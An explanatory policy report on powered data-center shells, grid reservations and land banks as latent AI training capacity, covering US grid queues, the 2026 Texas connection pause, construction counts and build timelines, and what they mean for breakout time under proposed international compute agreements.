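# Powered data-center shells, grid reservations and land banks as latent AI training capacity

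## What are powered shells, grid reservations and land banks?

A compute agreement is an international agreement that limits the computing power used to train AI models, or the chips available for it. No such agreement is in force, but researchers have drafted several, and each raises a question about data centers that have no chips in them. A party can keep every training run under the limit while holding land with building permits, a utility's promise of electricity, or finished but empty buildings. None of these trains a model, but once the chips arrive, any of them could let the party build an AI cluster sooner than if it started with a bare field.

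A land bank is land that a company buys or takes an option on before it decides to build. A grid reservation is a contract or approved study that commits a utility to serve a stated load at a site by a stated date. A powered shell is a finished building with utility power delivered to it, but without most of the cooling, the internal electrical equipment and the computers.

### What a training cluster needs

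An AI training cluster is a large group of specialised chips wired together to work on one model at once. Where companies build them depends mostly on electricity. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* uses OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, as its main example. The site covers 875 acres, and its developer plans to bring it to 1.2 gigawatts (GW). It runs first on on-site gas turbines, then on grid power as well.

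Grid power arrives at high voltage, so a large site needs a substation, a yard of transformers that lowers the voltage to a level the building can use. Diesel generators cover outages. The building can be modest. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts a facility drawing 10 megawatts (MW) at roughly 2,000 square metres. Cooling is harder because a single cabinet of 72 recent NVIDIA chips draws more than 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI, about ten times the load of a cabinet in an ordinary data center. Air cannot carry that much heat away, so operators pump liquid through metal plates on the chips and release the heat outdoors through chillers or cooling towers. The chips and the network that joins them come after that.

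The Canadian law firm Miller Thomson describes a continuum from bare land to powered shell to a commissioned facility full of hardware. Adding an intermediate stage on each side of the shell gives five stages of site readiness.

| Stage | Present | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Land held | Ownership of the site or an option on it, sometimes with suitable zoning | Permits, power, building, cooling, network, chips |
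| 2. Permits and grid power secured | Permission to build, and a dated commitment from a utility | Delivered power (often including the substation), building, cooling, network, chips |
| 3. Powered shell | Finished building, utility power on site, fibre connections within reach | Most internal power distribution and cooling, network equipment, chips |
| 4. Fitted-out hall without chips | Working power distribution, cooling and network equipment | Racks of AI chips |
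| 5. Running cluster | Everything | Nothing |

The work between stages 3 and 5 is the fit-out: installing the internal power distribution, cooling and network equipment, and then the racks.

Projects do not always go through the stages in order, and some shells are built before power is available. In Santa Clara, California, Digital Realty applied in 2019 to build a data center, and about six years later Fortune (2025) reported that the building was still an empty shell awaiting full power. A nearby 48 MW Stack Infrastructure project was also vacant, because the city's utility was not ready to supply it. Abilene's gas turbines, by contrast, are a way to start before the grid is ready.

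The distinction between the stages matters little for very small facilities, which don't need a land bank. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a facility with the computing speed of 100 high-end chips fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

### What the terms cover

Industry sources disagree about what a powered shell contains. In *Understanding Powered Shell Data Centers*, Netzer (2025) describes a secure building with power to the site and access to fibre, but without generators, cooling or an uninterruptible power supply (the equipment that bridges the gap when mains power fails). Miller Thomson says a shell typically includes backup generators, reinforced floors for heavy racks, and at least the space for chillers. The law firm BCLP counts basic power and cooling infrastructure as part of the shell. H5 Data Centers, an operator, says in *Powered Shell Data Centers* that there is no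 industry standard for power or space, and that many commitments start at about 500 kilowatts.

The disagreement matters because the missing cooling and electrical equipment must be installed before the shell becomes a usable hall. Two buildings both called powered shells could therefore need quite different amounts of work before they can run a model. A shell built before the AI boom, with floors and cooling routes designed for ordinary racks, may also need rework before it can take liquid-cooled ones.

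Around 2018, Digital Realty leased an entire 36 MW powered shell in Ashburn, Virginia, to one tenant, according to Data Center Frontier's *New Real Estate Strategies Help Cloud Builders Grow Faster*. The tenant began with 6 MW of finished space and expected to add more in phases until the building was full. For some time, then, most of the building was latent capacity, leased and planned for but without computers.

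"Warm shell" is an even looser term. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, drew attention to it when he said on a podcast that he had chips in inventory and no "warm shells to plug into". TechRadar explained the term as empty data-center buildings ready to house hardware. Chips need cooling as well as power, so a powered shell in Netzer's sense would not have helped Nadella much, and his warm shell must be at or near stage 4.

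A grid reservation is a utility's promise to deliver power to a site in the future, so its value depends on the utility keeping that promise. If a utility signs a contract to deliver 100 MW to a named site by the end of 2028, the developer has a reservation from the day of signing but no power until the substation and lines are working. Utilities often deliver power in phases, and Miller Thomson reports that the risk of utility delays is among the most heavily negotiated points in a powered-shell lease. Many leases signed before construction release both sides if the power has not arrived by a final date. A reservation is a stronger commitment than a place in an interconnection queue, the list of projects that have asked a grid operator for a connection, because most requests in a queue have not yet been agreed to by any utility.

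A site needs a substation to draw the power it has reserved. The transformers for a building the size of Stack's in Santa Clara would have to carry 48 MW around the clock. A site with a finished substation but no building is some way ahead of one with only a contract, although both belong at stage 2.

Land banks can arise by accident. Crusoe, the company developing Abilene, has another Texas project called Goodnight. Epoch AI reports that Crusoe cut its construction plans there from seven buildings to as few as three or four. If Crusoe keeps the land meant for the other buildings, it has a land bank next to a working data center, possibly with some of the same permits. But banked land may not be ready for a data center, since industrial or warehouse zoning may allow the shell but not the equipment that comes with it, such as diesel generators and fuel tanks.

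### How much computing a site can hold

Drafts of compute agreements use FLOP, single arithmetic operations by a computer, as their unit rather than buildings or megawatts. The total FLOP for a training run measures how much computing went into the model, and FLOP per second measures the speed of the chips. Speed is usually given in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of one NVIDIA H100 chip, about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision.

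*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) presents a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of any cluster faster than 16 H100-equivalents. An empty hall has no chips, so it falls below the monitoring threshold however much power it has.

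Koopmanschap and Barten use a rough conversion from megawatts to chips, in which 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW, or 1 kilowatt each. The relevant figure for a site is its IT power, the electricity available to the computers after cooling and losses.

A megawatt supports more computing power as chips improve, because newer chips need less power for the same speed. Epoch AI estimates Abilene's planned computers at 2×10^21 operations per second, or about two million H100-equivalents. At 1.2 GW, that is roughly 0.6 kilowatts each. At that rate, a 10 MW hall would hold about 17,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000, provided its floors and cooling could take the denser racks. An empty hall's potential computing power therefore grows with each generation of chips, and an inventory of sites in megawatts has to be converted again each time.

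The size of site that matters depends on where a ban on training runs sets its compute threshold. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working at 8-bit precision and half their rated speed, would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. On the same assumptions, 10,000 of them in a 10 MW hall would take a little over a day. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which name thresholds, and the outright bans on training runs range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At 10^27 FLOP, the 10 MW hall would need more than three years and a 100 MW hall about four months. A modest building in an industrial park would therefore be a site of concern under the strictest ban, while only large campuses would be under the loosest.

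Several small sites might also serve in place of a large one. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that progress in distributed training, which splits one run across separate clusters, may make even small clusters useful for large runs.

### Who builds before there is a tenant

A developer builds speculatively when it spends money on a site before any customer has signed for it. The developer EdgeCore, advertising its own approach in *Certainty Matters*, argues that the better firms put substantial capital into permits, equipment orders and early construction before they have contracts. But Miller Thomson notes that a powered shell with a creditworthy tenant is much easier to finance than a speculative build without power or a tenant.

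The powered shell is a compromise between those pressures. Netzer estimates that a shell costs $4–8 million per megawatt, against $12–13 million for a turnkey data center, which is ready for the customer's computers. Stopping at the shell lets a developer offer something soon in a market short of power, with perhaps half the money at risk. It also lets the eventual user choose the cooling system, which is a significant advantage when chip designs keep changing. Netzer adds that shells are a natural entry point for industrial developers who already know how to build large, plain buildings.

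Who pays for the fit-out depends on the deal. A hyperscaler (a company that runs data centers at the largest scale, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon or Meta) may lease the shell and do all the interior work itself. Alternatively, a data-center operator may lease it, do much of the fit-out and sublet the space to smaller customers. Or the developer may finish the building as turnkey space and recover the cost through higher rent.

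The chips cost far more than any of this. Scher and colleagues price 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, which makes 10,000 of them around $310 million. On Netzer's figures, the 10 MW building to house them would cost $40–80 million as a shell and $120–130 million as a turnkey facility. The shell would therefore be about a tenth to a fifth of the cost of the chips and finished building combined. Epoch AI estimates that construction and computers at Abilene cost $32 billion together, or about $27 million per megawatt. At that price, a shell's share would be higher, at 15 to 30 percent. On both estimates, a company or government can hold the shell for a fraction of what the running cluster would cost.

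### Commercial stock and deliberate hedges

Breakout time is the time from a party's decision to exceed an agreed limit to the end of a prohibited training run. It includes getting chips, getting a place to run them, installing them, and the run itself. Prepared sites can shorten the time needed to get a place for the chips and install them. Latent capacity is any asset that breaks no limit today but shortens breakout time.

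Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a state outside the agreement that has obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit but is only starting to build the facilities. Finke bases the notice period for withdrawing from the agreement on how long that construction would take, so that members have time to stay ahead. If the state already owned fitted-out halls, members would have less time than Finke allows.

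In the formal model in Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, computing capacity keeps growing during a pause that everyone respects. The later a party cheats, the faster it catches up with the frozen frontier and the less time the others have to respond. But the model combines chips, data centers and electricity into a single quantity, "compute", so it doesn't show how much of the effect would remain if a party stockpiled only buildings and power.

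Most of the known sites have ordinary commercial purposes, such as earning rent, securing scarce power before rivals do, or leaving room for a customer to grow. A state could hold the same assets as a deliberate hedge. Arms control scholars make a similar distinction for nuclear technology. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, Levite and Dalton (2026) distinguish nuclear latency, which a country acquires unintentionally as a by-product of peaceful or other military programmes, from nuclear hedging, in which it deliberately develops the means to build a weapon but stops short of building one.

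Applied to data centers, this distinction means that a developer with an unlet shell is latent, while a government that pays for empty halls so that it could leave an agreement quickly is hedging. There appears to be no public case of a state hedging this way. Finke describes a private version, in which AI developers who expect an agreement to lapse on a fixed date could spend the time until then preparing to expand.

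The nuclear comparison is weaker for distinguishing commercial shells from government reserves. Enriching uranium above 20 percent has few peaceful uses, so Levite and Dalton can list it among the activities that might mark a state as close to a weapon. No stage of data-center construction provides a similar sign. A shell that a developer built to rent to a cloud company has the same walls, transformers and cooling routes as one that a ministry ordered as a reserve, and a new lease can change its purpose.

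An agreement could itself create demand for empty halls. Scher and colleagues want chips consolidated into monitored facilities, and they expect that parties may first have to build more data-center space there.

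## How much prepared capacity exists, and how much is only on paper?

The amount of prepared capacity depends on the stage at which it is counted. Grid operators publish what developers have requested, property consultancies publish what builders have started and tenants have leased, and a few research firms sell counts made from satellite images. No register follows a site through all five stages, and most of the detailed figures come from the United States. Requests there total more than 1,000 GW, while some tens of gigawatts are under construction and about 150 MW of finished space is unlet in the eight main markets.

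### Requests in the grid queues

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) report in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that by June 2026, US interconnection queues held more than a terawatt (1,000 GW) of requests from large electricity users, about twice as much as six months earlier. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells a model of the data-center market, and consider the vast majority of the requests highly speculative. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) estimates that the US grid has never connected more than about 10 GW of new data centers in one year, a pace at which connecting everything in the queue would take about a century.

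Texas has the best-documented queue. Large requests to connect to the state's main grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), rose from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025 (Latitude Media, *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*, 2025). They reached 438 GW by June 2026 (Walton, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*, 2026) and 474 GW by early August. Data centers account for about nine-tenths of the queue. By comparison, the grid's record demand is 91 GW, reached on 22 July 2026, while more than 1,800 projects are seeking a connection (Casper, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*, 2026).

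ERCOT also sorts its queue by progress. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives the breakdown for April 2026, when the queue totaled 445.8 GW.

| Status in April 2026 | GW | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Requirements of Section 9.5 of ERCOT's planning rules met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to energize, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
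| Energized | 5.9 | 1.3% |

The 25 GW that had met the planning requirements or gained approval to energize is the closest published figure to a total for grid reservations in Texas. Even this is a generous estimate, because the breakdown does not show how many of the sites have a delivery date.

The bottom row leaves out some latent capacity. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) defines energized load by the highest demand each site has ever drawn, so a building with a 200 MW connection whose tenants have never used more than 50 MW counts as 50 MW.

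### Why requests outnumber projects

A developer with one customer and one 300 MW project can request power at three sites served by three utilities, adding 900 MW to the queues, and then build at the site with the earliest power date. If the sites are in different states, the requests sit in different queues and nobody has to match them up. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, large operators routinely bank land in several places and drop the sites that meet local opposition, often without any announcement.

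Scarcity also encourages early requests. BloombergNEF raised its forecast of US data-center power demand in late 2025 mainly because a wave of projects had joined queues early to secure power, according to Latitude Media's *Early-stage data centers are driving up US power demand forecasts*. Capacity under construction had barely changed.

Applying for a grid connection used to cost very little. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, now requires applicants to prove that they control their site and to disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase Project*). They do not have to disclose requests in other states. The law also sets a minimum study fee of $100,000, or $100 per megawatt for a 1 GW project. Knuhtsen and colleagues credit the law with slowing speculative filings, but that effect is hard to see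 in the totals, which more than doubled between November 2025 and August 2026.

The larger deposit came with "Batch Zero", the first group of projects ERCOT planned to study together rather than one by one. Most large projects had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July 2026 to join, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That is $50 million for a 1 GW site, about 1 percent of Netzer's cost estimate for the shell alone. Under a draft state rule described in National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), a developer who withdraws would pay the utility's costs and then recover only 20 percent of the remaining security. The regulator may soften that rule, because the state also wants projects to leave the queue.

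ERCOT's entry conditions for Batch Zero excluded more than half of the load. Applicants had to be ready to back their claims with leases, deeds and permits. In September, Batch Zero had 362 projects with 191.8 GW, and ERCOT had excluded 373 projects with over 300 GW (Weber 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). Together these exceed the August figure of 474 GW, so they must differ from it in date or basis.

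The remaining load is still twice the state's record demand, but it is not reserved capacity, because the study is meant to decide how much power each project can have. Before any pause, ERCOT did not expect a final transmission plan for the batch until the fall of 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026). Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's Public Utility Commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

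### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered the commission and ERCOT to stop connecting new data centers until they had audited them. The audit covers financing and tax incentives, power and water use, effects on neighbours, and ownership (Texas Public Radio, *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit*, 2026). ERCOT put the Batch Zero study on hold.

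The audit has two parts, according to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*. Projects of 75 MW or more that applied to Batch Zero must document the claims that made them eligible, and ERCOT will remove any whose claims were materially false. Projects of 25 MW or more that are not yet energized must answer questions about resources, subsidies and ownership.

Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) lists three groups that were exempt from the pause: data centers under construction with an approved connection, data centers that generate their own power, and data centers in the parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid. The pause therefore mostly affected land and unfinished power agreements, and powered shells and fitted-out halls were largely untouched.

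In September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. The campaign groups Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance found in October that some construction permits were still going through. Abbott then lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators pass new laws, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. On 16 November the environmental regulator resumed normal permit review, although ERCOT had finished collecting answers but had not published any findings. The first data-center permit after that appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project, Kern reports, citing Politico.

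By 3 December, 95 percent of the audited projects had responded. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present its findings on 17 December. Under the August order, new grid connections had to wait until then. Hinojosa takes office on 19 January and has pledged a moratorium of her own, so the queue could stay frozen well into 2027.

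The audit is the nearest thing so far to an official inventory of sites that don't yet run. ERCOT's survey has more than 250 questions, and the answers show who controls each project, but most of the detail will stay private. ERCOT asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish their answers, and by 3 December only six had signalled they might agree. ERCOT then stopped asking for exact coordinates and offered to publish only the county. Developers are evidently much less willing to share this information with the public than with a regulator that can refuse them a connection.

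### Federal queue rules

Elsewhere in the country, the rules are moving toward faster connections. On 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered the regional grid operators under its authority to justify their rules for large loads or propose new ones, and gave them until 17 August to respond. National Law Review's *FERC Show Cause Orders on Large Load Interconnection* (2026) explains that the orders apply to single sites with a peak demand of 50 MW or more and that FERC's concerns included speculative and duplicate requests. According to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. acts to accelerate power grid hook-ups for AI data centers*, FERC wants operators to handle requests within 90 days, a process that can now take years, but it did not set a single national rule.

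The rules could differ a good deal between regions. In October FERC rejected most of a plan under which PJM, the largest US grid operator, would have cut power first to large loads that had not brought matching new generation. FERC found that the plan intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

If the 90-day target is met anywhere, more queue entries there will become commitments with dates, and developers will have less reason to file early and in several places.

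### Capacity under construction

Counts of data-center construction come from firms with different purposes and definitions. BloombergNEF tracks computing capacity for energy analysts, and *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) reports its figures. MSCI, which supplies data to investors, published a worldwide total in *The data center boom* (2025). The property consultancies JLL and CBRE cover North America. *North American Data Center Vacancy to Remain Zero for Several Years* (GlobeSt, 2026) gives JLL's count at the end of 2025, and *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (Steele, 2026) gives its midyear count. CBRE published its count in *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026).

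| Source | Date | Region | What it counts | GW under construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold (BloombergNEF) | End of September 2025 | World | IT power, 831 sites | 23.1 |
| Arnold (BloombergNEF) | End of September 2025 | United States | IT power | 15.9 |
| MSCI | December 2025 | World | "New capacity" | Over 47 |
| GlobeSt (JLL) | End of 2025 | North America | Leased and owner-occupied | Over 35 |
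| Steele (JLL) | Mid-2026 | North America | Leased and owner-occupied | 66 |
| CBRE | Mid-2026 | Eight primary North American markets | Wholesale space for lease | 7.5 |

MSCI's total is about twice BloombergNEF's, although the two are only a couple of months apart. The gap is probably too large to come from BloombergNEF counting only the power for computers while MSCI counts the whole building, because cooling and losses would then have to consume as much electricity as the computers, far more than they do at a modern site. MSCI's *Capital Trends* (2026) also ranks developers by IT power, which suggests that MSCI uses the same measure as BloombergNEF.

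A difference in coverage is more likely. MSCI says its 47 GW would add about half to the world's capacity, which implies around 94 GW already built. Arnold's *New Data Center Hotspots Are Emerging* reports that BloombergNEF tracked 22.8 GW and called it more than a third of the existing market, which implies less than 70 GW. So the two firms disagree about the size of the industry as well as its growth. They may also treat campuses differently. A firm that counts a whole eight-building campus when the first foundation goes in will report far more than one that adds each building as work on it begins. Neither firm's public summary settles this. Arnold adds that BloombergNEF may learn of new starts late, which would make its total too low.

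The JLL and CBRE figures are easier to reconcile. JLL's 66 GW under construction covers the whole continent and includes 28 GW that companies are building for their own use. JLL places 77 percent of the total in "frontier" markets such as West Texas, Ohio and Louisiana, which CBRE's eight markets mostly leave out. Excluding the frontier markets leaves about 15 GW. If the owner-occupied share is the same in the remaining markets as elsewhere, about 9 GW of that is for lease, not far from CBRE's 7.5 GW.

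JLL's own total rose by about 31 GW in six months, nearly doubling, which is harder to explain. BloombergNEF counted only 3.8 GW of construction starts worldwide in the third quarter of 2025. Some of the gap may be a real surge, but JLL probably counts large campuses early. Its 66 GW is best read as the total size of projects where work has begun, not the capacity under construction today.

### Finished buildings without tenants

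Very little finished space is on the market. JLL reports 1 percent vacancy in North America for the third year running, with customers already committed to 95 percent of the capacity under construction. CBRE finds 1.4 percent vacancy in its eight markets. Its figures for each market add up to 148 MW available, out of the 10,903 MW inventory given in CBRE's *State of the Market* (2026). Tenants have leased 80.4 percent of the capacity under construction there. Vacancy is higher outside these markets, and CBRE's *Global Data Center Supply Can’t Keep Up with Demand* (2026) puts the world figure at 6.7 percent in early 2026.

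Both companies earn fees from leasing, selling and financing buildings, so they have an incentive to report scarcity, which helps persuade tenants to sign. But their vacancy rates agree with each other, and landlords have raised rents, which would be odd if they had many empty halls.

The greater difficulty in estimating latent capacity is that vacancy rates measure how much space is leased, not how much is filled with chips. Digital Realty's Ashburn shell had zero vacancy while most of it was still unfinished. A hall that Microsoft owns but has not yet filled doesn't count as vacant either, and the North American figures leave out China's part-empty computing hubs. CBRE reports that more US landlords now use "take or pay" clauses, which require tenants to pay for 60 to 85 percent of their reserved power even if they use less. These clauses should shrink the gap between leased and filled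 space, though tenants can still leave halls unused.

Where vacant space is air-cooled, converting it to liquid cooling can add more than six months, according to CBRE.

### The dispute over 2026 deliveries

In April 2026 Bloomberg published figures from the research firm Sightline Climate, which expected about 12 GW of US data centers to come online that year but found only about 5 GW under construction. Within days, several technology outlets had turned this into a claim that half of the year's data centers faced delay or cancellation. The investment bank Jefferies put the totals higher, at 12 GW started of 24 GW planned.

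Knuhtsen and colleagues reject the claim for two reasons. They say Sightline's 5 GW is far too low, because the two largest hyperscalers alone have more than that under construction. They also say most of the supposedly late projects were never going to open in 2026. For example, Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus called Data City with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images show no work on the site. The developer Cloudburst promised 50 MW of a 1.2 GW Texas campus by late 2026, yet some public estimates listed all 1.2 GW for that year. A forecaster who takes such announcements at face value will later record many delays.

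Over six months, SemiAnalysis's forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1 percent for hyperscalers' self-built sites and by less than 5 percent for leased ones. The forecast has been steady, but only the year's actual deliveries can show whether it is accurate. SemiAnalysis sells the competing model, and outsiders cannot check the site-by-site data behind it. Knuhtsen and colleagues accept that serious projects run late. They expect an Oracle campus in New Mexico to get its first power in 2029, not in early 2027 as Oracle has guided, because its gas pipeline has no approved route.

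A third estimate, from SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, helps separate the two disputes. *Data Center Construction Trends* (SynMax, 2026) found that developers had claimed nearly 600 projects and over 30 GW for 2026, of which about 200 projects and 10 GW were likely. SynMax estimates that the US added about 11 GW in 2025. If SynMax is right, Sightline's 5 GW understated the work under way, as Knuhtsen and colleagues argue, but about two-thirds of the capacity announced for 2026 will still not arrive on time. Most of the disagreement is over whether to call that missing capacity "delayed" or to say that it never existed.

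Further announcements won't necessarily be more reliable. BloombergNEF found that companies that have never built a data center are developing 52 of the 100 largest US projects. Those 52 projects total 87 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues begin to take a project seriously when it has at least two of three things: secured land, a defined power source, and permits. Orders for transformers and other equipment with long lead times also count heavily, because they require deposits.

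### How much could be usable within a year?

Here, "usable" capacity means US sites that could have power, cooling and space ready for computers within twelve months, whether or not anyone has the chips. The simplest estimate comes from recent completions, at 10 or 11 GW a year. BloombergNEF's ceiling of 10 GW of new grid connections a year supports a similar figure, although on-site generation can add to it. Data-center operators had about 7.5 GW of on-site gas power under construction in March 2026, most of it probably in the United States, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026).

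The construction counts give a wider range. BloombergNEF expected its 22.8 GW to come online over three years, or less than 8 GW a year worldwide. JLL's 66 GW would add about 26 GW a year in North America if spread evenly to the end of 2028. That is probably too high, given how early JLL appears to count campuses.

Prepared capacity is probably 10 to 20 GW, with the lower half of the range more likely. That is 1 to 2 percent of the terawatt in US queues. The Texas figures are consistent with this estimate. Projects approved to energize made up 0.7 percent of the state's queue in April, or just under 6 percent when combined with every project that had met the planning requirements. The estimate could be too low if hyperscalers hold many fitted-out halls that vacancy figures don't include, and too high if transformers or local opposition delay more sites than they did in 2025.

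Nearly all of this capacity has an owner or tenant waiting for it. If 5 percent is uncommitted, as in JLL's pipeline, 0.5 to 1 GW would be open to a newcomer, plus the 148 MW already vacant in CBRE's markets. A government that could redirect leased buildings could draw on the full 10 to 20 GW. Even the uncommitted part is large by the standards of a compute agreement. At Abilene's planned density, 1 GW would support about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which could finish a 10^27 FLOP training run in about a week under Scher and colleagues' assumptions.

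## How long does each step from bare land to a running cluster take?

A developer that starts from bare land today needs about 18 to 36 months to get a large AI cluster running if it generates its own electricity, and four years or more if it waits for a new grid connection. Starting from a powered shell takes about 4 to 10 months, and starting from a fitted-out hall takes one or two. These figures assume the developer already has the chips.

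The steps overlap, so adding up their durations overstates the total time. A utility can study a grid connection while the developer applies for permits, and a factory can build the transformers while a crew pours the foundations. The table below labels a figure "measured" if it comes from an industry survey or dated observation, "estimated" if it comes from arithmetic or expert judgement, "assumed" if an analyst chose it as a default, and "claimed" if it comes from a company's statement about its own work.

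| Step | Months | Basis | What can run at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | 3–21, including the site search | Estimated | Grid study, equipment orders |
| Grid study and connection | 48 or more | Estimated | Everything up to the final tests |
| Transformers | 29 | Measured | Everything up to the final tests |
| Switchgear | 10 | Measured | Permits, shell, part of the fit-out |
| Shell | About 10 | Estimated | Grid work, equipment orders |
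| Fit-out, including racks, network and testing | 5 | Assumed | Grid work, and building work on the next hall |
| Racks and network alone | 1–2 | Claimed | Fit-out of the next hall |

### Permits and power

Local governments issue building, water and air-quality permits on their own schedules, and no national figure for how long they take appears to exist. Subtracting construction time from total project time gives a crude estimate. Quartz (2026), citing Power Magazine, reports that siting, building and commissioning a large data center takes 18 to 36 months. SemiAnalysis found that comparable training clusters built by firms such as Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took around 15 months, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. The difference of 3 to 21 months includes the site search as well as the permits, so the permits alone probably take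 less. A state can also pause permits, as Texas did in the fall of 2026.

Connecting to the grid takes much longer. For a large data center, it took 12 to 18 months in 2022 and now takes four years or more, according to Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center*. That period covers the utility's load studies, transmission planning and equipment purchases, the construction of lines and substations, and regulatory approval. The wait has grown as projects have become larger and queues longer. It can be longer still if a site needs new transmission lines, which Quartz says take five to ten years to plan, permit and energize. FERC's 90-day target would shorten the paperwork at the start of this process but not the construction at the end.

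Transformers are part of that wait, and a developer who builds its own substation has to order them too. In the second quarter of 2025, buyers of large power transformers waited 128 weeks on average, or about 29 months, according to *Mind the gap* by the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie. The wait for switchgear, the cabinets of breakers that control and protect the power supply, was 44 weeks. The transformer wait was around 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024, according to the firm's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*.

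Waits are no shorter in more recent figures. E&E News' *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B* cites a 2026 Wood Mackenzie estimate that electrical equipment generally takes 18 to 36 months to get. PwC analysts put the wait for the highest-capacity transformers at up to four years, according to pv magazine USA (2026). The wait for generator step-up transformers, which raise a power plant's output to grid voltage, passed 160 weeks in the first quarter of 2026, according to ColoradoBiz. Smaller distribution transformers have become easier to get, though Power Magazine still reports an estimated 10 percent shortfall for 2025, compared with 30 percent for power transformers.

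These waits apply to new orders. A developer that reserved a factory slot two years ago doesn't face them, and neither does a utility with a spare transformer. Wood Mackenzie says the shortage is pushing developers and utilities to book production further ahead, so some already hold places in manufacturers' queues. Developers can also prepare in this way without owning any land.

### From foundations to first training

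If a leading developer needs 15 months from groundbreaking to a running cluster, and the fit-out takes 5 of them, the shell takes about 10. This estimate is only as reliable as the 5-month figure, which comes from Epoch AI. For sites it monitors by satellite, Epoch assumes by default that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is finished, which covers interior work, rack installation and network integration. If cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch postpones the estimated start date until some appears. Epoch calls 150 days typical, but its estimated start dates can't confirm this because they are based on that assumption.

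Some fit-outs will take longer than five months because switchgear takes ten months to arrive. A builder who wants to finish in five must order it well before the roof goes on. A party that took over an empty shell with nothing on order could spend most of a year waiting for switchgear. Converting an air-cooled hall to liquid cooling causes a similar delay.

Racks go in quickly once the room is ready. They usually arrive as complete cabinets, which the crew connects to power, coolant and the network. The best evidence on speed comes from xAI's first cluster in Memphis, Colossus 1. Epoch estimates that it had 25,000 H100-equivalents in place on 11 August 2024 and 100,000 on 2 September, an average of about 3,400 added a day.

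There is no separate published figure for how long testing takes. Engineers have to check the power and cooling under load, then find the faulty chips and cables before the cluster is reliable enough for a long training run. The 150-day default allows time for this, but a builder can save time by testing one hall while a crew fills the next.

### What the satellite studies measure

Epoch's build-time study tracks each campus through three milestones. Construction counts as started when land clearing or building work appears in satellite images, or when a local permit confirms it. The site counts as operational at the first sign of a live electrical load, or when a finished building has cooling and power equipment. The last milestone is 1 GW of total facility power, including cooling and losses.

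Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the first milestone to the last for the US sites it covers. This is the best public range for very large sites, but much of it was a forecast. No site had reached 1 GW when Epoch published it in November 2025, so each interval ran from an observed start to a predicted end. Epoch expected five sites to reach 1 GW in the first seven months of 2026. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2, its second Memphis cluster.

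Epoch acknowledges other weaknesses in its data. Sharp satellite images arrive irregularly, and the more frequent ones are coarse and sometimes cloudy. Some companies call a site "operational" when it first draws power, others when its first computers are working. By the time Epoch records a site as having passed 1 GW, it may already be at 1.2 or 1.5 GW. Plans also change after construction begins. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025.

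The satellite-monitoring firm SynMax compared the dates of land clearing, first structure and completion for a larger sample of 138 projects, totaling 9 GW, that were due online in 2025. The median build was five months shorter than older planning models assume. Large campuses finished at least as fast as smaller facilities, which SynMax attributes to standard modular designs, closer control of suppliers and temporary structures.

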